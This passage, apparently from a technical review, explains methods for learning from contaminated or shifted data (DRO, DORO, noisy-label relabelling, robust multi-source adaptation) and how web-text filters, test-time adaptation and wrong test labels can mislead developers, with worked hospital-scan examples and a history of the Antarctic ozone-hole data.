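When the loss counts errors, total variation gives a finite answer, but worst-case training chooses the same classifier as ERM because replaced test cases raise every classifier's worst-case error by the same amount. If the best rule errs on 3% of clean cases and the adversary can replace 5% of the training cases and 5% of the test cases, the limit is 3% + 2 × 5% + 5% = 18%, compared with 8% if P* were known.

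Finally, the definition can be impossible to meet. If some rule is perfect on clean data and the test data are not shifted, R(δ₂) is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it. In general, no algorithm can reach zero from corrupted data. For such cases, Awasthi and colleagues offer a weaker standard, which compares the algorithm with the best result achievable from the corrupted distribution alone.

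### Are the two aims aligned or opposed?

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that robustness at training time and robustness at test time are aligned, which seems to conflict with Blanchet and colleagues' contrast between best-case and worst-case searches. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) go further than that contrast in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*. They call one common form of DRO the opposite of robust estimation because its worst case puts weight only on the examples with the largest losses.

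The earlier example of 95 brightness readings of 0 and five of 10 shows how both can be right. Guarding against any subgroup of at least 5% pulled the correction θ up to 5. Now suppose the hospital instead guards against every future reading moving by up to δ. The worst move for each reading z is directly away from θ, so the worst-case loss is the average of

(|z − θ| + δ)² = (z − θ)² + 2δ|z − θ| + δ²

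The first term alone would give the mean and the second alone the median. The best correction is 0.5 − 0.9δ until it reaches 0, at a δ of about 0.56. A larger guard against displacement thus reduces the influence of the outliers, although this too is a min-max search. (The theorem itself would not cover typing errors of this size, because moving a reading from 0 to 10 is a displacement of 10.)

So the disagreement depends largely on the uncertainty set. The proof requires a distance that works in both directions, and the subgroup set lacks one. If the tens are typing errors, reweighting the archive can recover the clean data by giving the tens no weight, but no reweighting of clean zeros can produce a ten. The search around the corrupted data therefore includes distributions made entirely of errors. These lie outside every such set around P*, so step 2 of the proof fails.

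The conflict also depends on the loss. If developers count errors, the error rate on the worst 5% of examples is 20 times the overall rate, up to a maximum of 100%. Minimising one rate then minimises the other, so the subgroup method does not favour outliers. The conflict appears with the graded losses developers use in practice, which count a badly misfitted example more than a slightly misfitted one.

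Even with a suitable distance and loss, alignment is useful only if R stays small at the larger radius. A wide margin ensures this in the score example, but nobody knows how fast R grows with the radius for chest X-rays.

### Why outliers destabilise DRO

The subgroup method, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), trains on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. If 1% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they get 1% of the weight in ordinary training, 10% when α = 10%, and 100% when α = 1%. The examples in the worst fraction also change as the model changes, so training can jump from one set of errors to another.

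*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with Wasserstein DRO. An outlier far from the clean data can move the corrupted distribution far from the clean one, so developers need a large radius to include the clean one. In the earlier example, replacing one scan in 100 with a blank white frame moved the data by a Wasserstein distance of 5. A radius of 5 also admits a population in which every scan is brighter by 5, which the hospital may have no reason to expect, and the model becomes too cautious. The paper enlarges the uncertainty set by allowing examples to be removed, with a penalty that doesn't depend on how far away they are. The penalty for removing one scan in 100 is only about 0.01, times a weight that the developers choose. The method also needs a score for how suspicious each example looks, because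 the enlarged set still contains corrupted distributions.

In the 2021 paper *DORO*, Zhai and three colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, to test the effect of outliers. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records with ERM and two DRO methods, CVaR and χ²-DRO. χ²-DRO is the softer of the two and limits the average squared change in the examples' weights. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimisation was working.

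The researchers then removed the 200 records that an ERM model fitted worst, retrained it, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 records, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. The removed fifth must have included some correct but difficult records, which weakens this evidence. The researchers got more convincing evidence by flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

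### Discarding some hard examples and emphasising the rest

DORO combines the two responses to a high loss. In each small batch of training data, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Compute the loss on every example and sort the losses.
2. Set aside the fraction η with the highest losses as probable outliers.
3. Compute the worst-case loss on the remaining examples, for instance the average over the worst fraction α.
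4. Adjust the model to reduce it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 brightness readings. Of these, 900 are 0, 90 are genuine readings of 4 from a rare type of scanner, and 10 are typing errors of 100. The table compares corrections by their squared loss on each type of scanner.

| Method | Correction | Loss, usual scanners | Loss, rare scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.36 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Drop the worst 1%, then take the mean | 0.36 | 0.1 | 13 |
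| CVaR on the worst 5% | 20 | 400 | 256 |
| DORO, dropping 1%, then CVaR on the worst 5% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DORO, dropping 10%, then CVaR on the worst 5% | 0 | 0 | 16 |

CVaR does far worse than the mean, even for the rare scanner it should protect. Dropping the right 1% of the readings fixes this, but dropping 10% also removes every reading from the rare scanner, so the method no longer protects it.

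Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on 162,770 celebrity photographs (to recognise blond hair) and on 269,038 online comments (to recognise toxic ones). Training did not use group labels such as race or sex. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group it classified least accurately.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DRO with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
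| Reoffending | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| Photographs | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on the corresponding DRO method every time, but the 0.5-point gain for χ²-DRO on photographs is well within the margin of error. On the reoffending data, DORO only just beat ERM. Protecting the worst group also lowered overall accuracy on the photographs, from 95.0% with ERM to 82.2% with χ²-DRO and DORO.

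The gain in stability was clearer. On the photographs, DORO cut the standard deviation of CVaR's overall accuracy across training passes from 11.5 percentage points to 4.0. For χ²-DRO, it cut the standard deviation from 8.9 to 1.6, still more than ERM's 0.7.

These results depend on group labels in the validation data, which developers may lack. Zhai and colleagues used the labels to choose the best version of each model, and found no satisfactory way to choose without them. The best α also bore little relation to the size of the smallest group. DORO worked best when α was 25%, although that group made up about 0.8% of the photographs. The best η was 0.5%, which the researchers guess is close to the true rate of bad labels.

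If the average squared loss on clean data is at most σ², the model that minimises the DORO objective with CVaR has a clean worst-case loss within order √η of the best possible, and no method can improve on that order. The bound on the loss of the worst group is less helpful because it is never lower than 3σ√(η/(1 − η))/α. With σ = 1, η = 1% and α = 10%, that is about 3, which is no use as a bound on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

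### DRO with adversarially contaminated data

Li and colleagues point out that these results concern the exact minimiser of the DORO objective, and nobody has shown that the batch algorithm finds it. They ask for a method that reduces to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination. Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO, which represents both contamination and shift in one uncertainty set, does not meet the first condition, because it becomes a variant of CVaR as its permitted displacement shrinks to zero, and outliers can dominate CVaR.

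In their own setting, an adversary inspects the clean training sample and replaces a fraction η of it. Separately, the test inputs may later move away from the clean distribution by an average distance of at most ρ, while their labels stay the same. The model is linear, so its loss depends on the input x only through the score w·x. The loss must also be convex and have a slope of at most ζ, as with logistic loss or absolute error.

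Under these conditions the worst-case search has a simple answer. Moving an input by a distance t changes its score by at most t‖w‖, and so changes its loss by at most ζt‖w‖. The average move is at most ρ, so the objective becomes

E_P* ℓ(w·x, y) + ρζ‖w‖

The second term, which protects against shift, is a penalty on large weights and does not depend on the data. Corrupted records can therefore affect the method only through the first term.

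To handle that term, the algorithm gives each training example a coefficient that sets its influence on the model. It then estimates the average of the inputs multiplied by their coefficients. Corrupted records could distort this average, so the algorithm uses a robust mean estimate, similar to the spectral filter. It updates the weights w, recomputes the coefficients and repeats. The limit on the slope keeps every coefficient bounded, so the clean examples still have a limited spread after the multiplication, as the robust estimate requires.

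If clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the resulting worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

‖w*‖σζ√η

where w* is the best set of weights. Cutting the contamination to a quarter halves this limit, but collecting more data doesn't remove it. The method needs on the order of d/η examples for d measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 measurements and 1% contamination, that is about 100,000.

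Li and colleagues describe this as the first efficient method with a rigorous guarantee against both problems. That seems a little generous, since one of the 2022 algorithms by Awasthi and colleagues already handled replaced and displaced training data together with displaced test data. But that algorithm requires normally distributed inputs, while Li and colleagues assume only a bound on the variance, which is a much weaker condition. Neither result covers deep networks. Li and colleagues' method also can't handle squared loss, because the slope of that loss is unbounded and its worst-case value under this distance is infinite.

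### Wrong labels across several sources

Neural networks need other methods. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (Wang, Liu and Plummer, 2025) covers the case where the training data come from several sources and some labels are wrong. The model must work on those sources and on a new one. The developers have no data from the new source, unlike in domain adaptation.

A correct example from an unusual source can be hard to tell from a mislabelled one. The researchers first demonstrated this on handwritten digits rotated by four different angles, with 30% of the labels switched between confusable digits such as 1 and 7. They measured how far each digit's features lay from the average for its class and angle. The distances for the right digit at another angle overlapped with those for the wrong digit at the same angle. Discarding every doubtful example would also remove useful ones, since more than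 20% of the examples that determined a simple classifier's boundary lay in this overlap.

Methods for noisy labels made this mistake on real data. UNICON, which relabels examples it judges to be mislabeled, was tested on VLCS, a combination of four photograph collections. The examples it accepted as clean came mostly from one collection, LabelMe, and it treated most of another, SUN09, as noise, although both collections have many wrong labels.

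Wang and colleagues propose a method called DL4ND, which uses the sources to separate the two kinds of difference.

1. Train the model normally for a short time.
2. Divide the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group.
3. For each class in each source, average the features of the low-loss examples.
4. Relabel each high-loss example with the class whose average is closest, using only averages from other sources.
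5. Continue training with the new labels.

Step 4 matters because a mislabelled image may resemble images of its wrong class from the same source for superficial reasons, such as a shared background colour. It is less likely to resemble images of that class from a different source. On camera-trap photographs of wildlife with 40% wrong labels, 74% of the new labels were correct when images were compared across sources, against 64% when they were compared within a source.

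The study covered seven datasets, 12 existing methods and 20 combinations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over familiar and new sources, for VLCS and for CHAMMI-CP, a very noisy set of microscope images of cells. SAGM and SWAD are training methods designed to help a model generalise to new sources.

| Method | Photographs (VLCS) | Cell images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.6 | 59.8 |
| SAGM and SWAD | 89.5 | 59.9 |
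| SAGM and SWAD, with UNICON | 85.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, with UNICON relabelling equally in every source | 88.1 | 61.6 |
| SAGM and SWAD, with DL4ND | 90.3 | 61.9 |

Adding UNICON to a method that works well on new sources made performance on the photographs worse than with plain ERM. Forcing UNICON to relabel the same share of examples from every source recovered most of the lost performance, which supports the explanation that it had wrongly treated whole sources as noise.

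The paper also states that label noise makes methods for new sources largely ineffective, but its results are more mixed. On pictures of household objects, SAGM beat ERM on new sources by 3.5 points with clean labels and by 5.4 points with 40% wrong labels. On the wildlife photographs, label noise moved SAGM from 5 points ahead of ERM to 3 points behind. DL4ND did not always help either. On the wildlife photographs with 20% wrong labels, it lowered the accuracy of another strong method, ERM++, from 45.0% to 43.2% on new sources.

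DL4ND requires developers to know which source each example came from. It would presumably also fail if every source had the same fault. If all the hospitals used the same faulty program to label implant patients, those patients would have low losses everywhere, and the averages in step 3 would include them.

### When whole sources are bad

Sometimes it is more useful to decide which sources to trust than which records. In *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider labelled data from many sources and unlabelled data from a new population. Most sources differ from the new population only by label shift, which means that the class proportions can differ but each class looks the same. Up to a fraction ε of the sources violate this assumption in an unknown way.

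Suppose 40 hospitals share their archives, and in eight of them pneumonia scans look different because of how staff prepared the images. A developer wants to know the share of pneumonia patients, q, at a new hospital. For each archive and each candidate q, the method mixes the archive's ill and healthy scans in that proportion and measures the mismatch with the new scans, using maximum mean discrepancy. For the 32 sound archives, the mismatch should be lowest near the true share. The method then alternates between two steps:

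1. For the current q, drop the eight archives whose removal leaves the most uniform set of mismatches.
2. Adjust q to reduce the average mismatch of the other 32.

A refined version of the method compares how much the mismatch changes between the current q and a rough earlier estimate, rather than the mismatch itself. Much of the sampling noise affects both values equally and cancels out, which makes bad archives easier to spot. After estimating q, the method reweights the classes in the archives and trains a classifier, again dropping archives that look anomalous.

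Xu and colleagues show that when each archive holds n scans, the bad archives add an error roughly proportional to √(ε/n). This error shrinks as the archives grow, unlike the √η limit for contaminated records, which more data can't reduce. A bad archive can escape notice only if it differs from the sound ones by no more than sampling noise, and larger archives have less of that noise. With ε = 20%, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 lowers √(ε/n) from 0.045 to 0.0045.

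The search can stop at a local optimum, and the developers must supply an upper limit on ε. If they allow for eight bad archives but there are twelve, at least four remain in every average.

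## What goes wrong when the wrong setting is assumed

A trimming method set to delete the worst-fitting 5% of an archive will delete 5% whether those records contain clerical errors or describe patients with a rare disease. The developers can't tell from the output that they have assumed the wrong setting, and the overall test score may even improve.

### Rare cases mistaken for corruption

Suppose an archive has 10,000 scans, including 500 scans of children and 200 mislabeled scans of adults. After a few training passes, a network fits most of the adult scans well. It fits the scans of children poorly because there are few of them, and it fits the mislabeled scans worst. The developers guess that 5% of the labels are wrong and delete the 500 scans with the highest loss. This removes all 200 mislabeled scans, but also 300 scans of children.

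The archive now has 9,300 correctly labelled adults and 200 children, so the children's share has fallen from 5% to 2.1%. Suppose the cleaning lowers the model's error on adults from 5% to 3.5% and raises its error on children from 20% to 40%. On a test set with the original mix, the overall error falls from 5.75% to about 5.3%, so the cleaning looks like a success, but at a children's hospital the model would make twice as many mistakes.

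A better guess, 2%, would have solved the problem here, but only because every wrong label had a higher loss than every child. In real data, the losses overlap. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives one reason. A model trained on unbalanced classes tends to be underconfident about the smaller class and overconfident about the larger one, so a detector that flags labels with low predicted probability will flag the smaller class too often. In the paper's illustration, each of two classes has five wrong labels, and the detector flags every example of the smaller class. Calibration, which adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often it is right, largely removes this bias.

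Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, measured the effect of trimming on the COMPAS reoffending data. The smallest of four groups, defined by sex and outcome, had the highest average loss throughout training, so trimming would remove its members most often. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a model with and without iterative trimmed loss. Trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6%, but it also widened the gap between the sexes from 0.123 to 0.145. (The gap is the largest difference between one sex's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true outcome.)

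Trimming does not always have this effect. When Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of one chosen group instead, trimming narrowed the gap from 0.668 to 0.573, and it also did so in both of their tests on artificial data. A filter that removes bad labels can help the group that has them. To reduce the gap further, they limited each group's share of the selected examples. With the original 10% of labels flipped, this cut the gap to 0.044, with an accuracy of 52.1%.

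Methods that shrink a dataset to save computing time can lose the same kinds of example. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. One common measure of difficulty counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it. This count identified the birds on unusual backgrounds with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for guessing. A developer who keeps only the easy examples would therefore lose many of the pictures from which a model could learn that the background doesn't determine the bird.

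Difficulty scores based on distances between a pretrained network's features performed close to chance on three more realistic datasets, so they are less likely to exclude a group by accident. But choosing a less biased subset did not reliably produce a model that did well on every group.

Protecting every difficult example does not solve the problem either, because some of them are mislabelled. Waterbirds itself contains wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes, and errors can be concentrated in a minority group. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) tested a method that looks for minority examples among a model's mistakes. As label noise increased, mislabelled majority examples outnumbered the real minority ones, and accuracy on the worst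 group fell sharply. Distributionally robust optimisation has the same weakness when the data contain outliers.

### Filters on the training text of language models

Developers of language models delete much of the text they collect from the web because they consider it toxic or low-quality. They can't read billions of pages, so they rely on lists of banned words and small classifiers. These filters also remove valid text, and do so unevenly.

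In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) matched web pages to their creators' self-descriptions and ran ten filters on the pages. One set of simple rules, about features such as length and repetition, removed 47% of pages from a cluster of sites about women's fashion but 19% from a cluster about law. It removed 42% of pages by jewelry designers and 16% by counsellors. Removal rates varied much less between world regions, from 26% to 31%.

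Filters can also remove more of one dialect than another. The text collection C4 exists in two versions, one filtered with a list of banned words and one not. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find documents in African American Language in both. By their counts, the word list cut the whole collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but cut the documents in this dialect by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. In a separate test on web text, 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove this dialect than mainstream English.

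The 37% is only a rough estimate because the classifier was unreliable. Annotators who speak the dialect found its features in only 23% to 45% of the texts they checked, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the remaining texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The word list also partly worked as intended, removing many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

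Which group loses the most text depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted sentences that mention real people. A list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the sentences about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men. A quality filter removed more of the sentences about Western men (44.6%) than about Western women (33.1%). A developer who tested only the word list would therefore be wrong about which group loses more in the whole process.

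In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked whether people agree with such filters. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people, though a list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the transgender mentions than of the cisgender ones. Two students judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

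Some quality classifiers partly measure style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three classifiers that score educational value from 0 to 5 all gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. With a pass mark of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of documents passed each classifier after rewriting, although their originals had scored 2 or lower. A filter like this can reject a useful page for its informal style and accept a poor one that reads like an encyclopedia article.

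These studies measure what filters remove, but not how much worse the resulting models become for the people concerned. Developers can still learn a lot by reading a random sample of the deleted text, sorted by source and dialect.

### The satellite readings of the ozone hole

Teachers of statistics often say that software discarded the evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole, mistaking a real change for bad data, but the people who processed the satellite readings dispute this. UBC's *Outlier Detection* (2021), a set of lecture slides on machine learning, states that the hole appeared in satellite data from 1976 and that a quality-control algorithm hid it until 1985.

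In 1990 Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, answered an inquiry from the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, who printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. McPeters wrote that the software never threw readings out. It flagged any value below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 millimetres thick) as possibly wrong, because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. Ozone in the hole first fell below that threshold in October 1983, so this flag could not have hidden the hole since 1976.

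When NASA processed the October 1983 satellite readings in mid-1984, the team noticed a sudden increase in flags. It sensibly checked the flagged readings against a trusted sample, the only ground measurements it had. These came from the South Pole station, which reported a normal 300 units. The error was in the trusted sample, because the station's staff had taken the measurements at the wrong wavelengths.

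Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that new South Pole data from October 1984 confirmed the satellite readings. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract on its findings that December. Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their own discovery in May 1985, before the NASA team presented its results.

Bhartia and McPeters took part in these events and have a reputation to defend, so other accounts are useful. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt calls the standard story "mostly true, but not quite" and blames the delay on poor communication. The British group had written to NASA about its low readings in October 1983, but the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments. A reader's comment below Schmidt's article quotes Farman,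 who recalled that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and no one was looking at it. But Farman also said NASA knew of the low values by about January 1985, months before his paper appeared.

There may have been an earlier warning. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls plotting the places where NASA's software had failed to produce valid readings from 1970 and 1971. The failures caused by improbably low ozone lay mostly over the Antarctic. He showed his plots to the team in 1978, and the senior scientists discussed this pattern for most of an hour without reaching a conclusion.

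The evidence contradicts the claim that an algorithm deleted the ozone hole data, but flagging probably did contribute to the delay. Flagging was reasonable, since the software could not calculate such low values reliably. The useful signal was that the flags were concentrated over one continent in one season, whereas random transmission errors would have been scattered across the globe and the year. A hospital could apply the same test by counting rejected scans by machine and by month, and keeping the originals for later review.

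### Anomalies mistaken for a new population

Test-time adaptation treats every new input as evidence about the population. If some of the inputs are faulty or adversarial, the model adapts to them, and its answers for ordinary patients get worse.

A common form of adaptation uses each batch to recalculate the average that the network's normalisation layers subtract. If Bar and colleagues' two classes are now healthy patients with signals around −1 and ill patients with signals around 1, a boundary at 0 separates them with 84% accuracy. But if 5 of the 100 scans in a batch are blank frames with a signal of 20, they raise the batch average from 0 to 1, and the network subtracts 1 from every signal. It then misses half of the ill patients instead of 16%, and its accuracy on real patients falls to 74%.

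If a new scanner had raised every signal by 1, the same subtraction would have been correct. The batch average is 1 in both cases, so a method that uses only the average can't distinguish a batch with five blank frames from a batch shifted by a new scanner.

Adaptation by minimising entropy can cause lasting harm even if every input looks normal. Suppose the method can adjust only an offset added to the model's log-odds of pneumonia, with a step size of 0.01. Someone sends 1,000 copies of a scan to which the model gives a 73% chance of pneumonia. Each copy raises the offset slightly, because a higher probability means lower entropy. After all 1,000, the model gives this scan a 95% chance, and the odds for every other patient have risen about sevenfold. A patient who should get 20% now gets 64%. The offset does not reset when the copies stop.

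Bar and colleagues describe two safeguards from earlier work. One is to skip inputs on which the model is very uncertain, and the other is to restore the original model when its average entropy falls too low. Skipping uncertain inputs might exclude the scan in this example, but it would not exclude a scan that already has an output of 95%, and a thousand copies of that scan would still multiply everyone's odds by about 2.7. Restoring the original model would eventually undo the damage, but only after the model had misread some patients' scans. Bar and colleagues' own method is designed to adapt only after a change, but a long run of copies is a change, so the method could adapt to that too.

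In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) demonstrated such an attack on real networks. They placed a small share of malicious inputs in each batch, which made the adapting models misclassify ordinary inputs in the same batch. The attack worked against six adaptation methods. A model with fixed parameters and fixed averages would not have this weakness, because it classifies each input independently of the others.

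The model's confidence can rise as its accuracy falls, so the developers can't rely on it to notice the problem. They can keep a frozen copy of the original model and regularly run it and the adapted version on a fixed set of ordinary scans with checked labels. If the adapted version does worse, they should inspect the recent inputs before adapting further. But a drop can also follow a change of scanner, so they need some labelled recent scans to decide which version to use.

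### Wrong evaluation labels mistaken for model failure

Wrong labels in a test set can lead developers to choose the wrong model. Suppose 600 of 10,000 test scans have wrong labels. Model A diagnoses all 600 correctly, and the scoring program counts every one as a mistake. Model B has learned the same error that is in the labels, and its answers match 300 of the wrong ones. Each model also makes 400 real mistakes on the other scans. Model A therefore scores 90% and Model B 93%, even though Model A makes fewer real mistakes.

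| | Measured error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 4% |
| Model B | 7% | 7% |

The developers would choose B, which makes 75% more mistakes on patients. More test scans from the same source would only make them more confident in the wrong choice.

Labeling errors in test data can look like a shift. If staff at a new hospital mislabel a random 10% of scans, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 14% there, and a team that saw 5% at the old hospital may conclude that the population has changed. If the team then retrains the model on the new labels, the mislabeled scans raise its true error.

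*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports how common label errors are in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and people checked them. On average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet's validation set at least 6% were.

Label errors in a test set can also affect how models rank. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images in the ImageNet test set rose by about 6 percentage points. At the actual share, ResNet-50 still led, so the errors had not changed that ranking. Such errors matter more when the models perform similarly or more of the labels are wrong.

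Later audits found similar problems in tests for language models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports an expert re-check of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. It estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. In virology, 57% of the checked questions did. Some of these questions are unclear rather than wrongly marked. But once the best models miss only a few percent of the questions, differences between their scores may largely reflect the faulty ones.

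Errors in a test set can also hide the benefit of cleaning the training data. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) used data on 870,514 apps to predict which ones Google would remove from its store. Removing suspected wrong labels from the training data never improved the AUROC, which was 0.793 for the main model without cleaning. The paper gives two reasons. First, all three detectors agreed on only 7,598 suspect apps, less than 1% of the data, so correcting those could hardly change an average. Second, the test labels came from the same collection process as the training labels, so a model that had learned the right answer for a mislabelled type of app would score lower for it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the cleaning worked, which only a test set with checked labels could show.

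### Mistaken assumptions and first checks

The table begins with the confusions described above and adds three that arise with other methods.

| Assumed setting | Actual setting | Resulting error | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Rare but valid cases | The filter deletes a minority, and the model fails on it | Trace a random sample of deleted records, group by group |
| Faulty measurements | A real change in the population | Developers overlook the change or report it late | Count flags by place and date, and seek a second independent measurement |
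| A new population | Faulty or hostile inputs | The model adapts to them and misreads ordinary cases | Compare it with a frozen copy on checked examples |
| A failing model or a shift | Wrong evaluation labels | Developers reject the better model or retrain a sound one | Have experts relabel a random part of the test set without seeing the old labels |
| Rare but valid cases | Wrong training labels | Robust optimisation concentrates on the errors | Audit the examples with the largest weights |
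| Clean training data for a detector | Hidden anomalies | The detector accepts similar anomalies in use | Inspect the training examples with the highest anomaly scores |
| A few anomalous inputs | A new population | The system refuses most cases | Measure what share of recent inputs it refuses |
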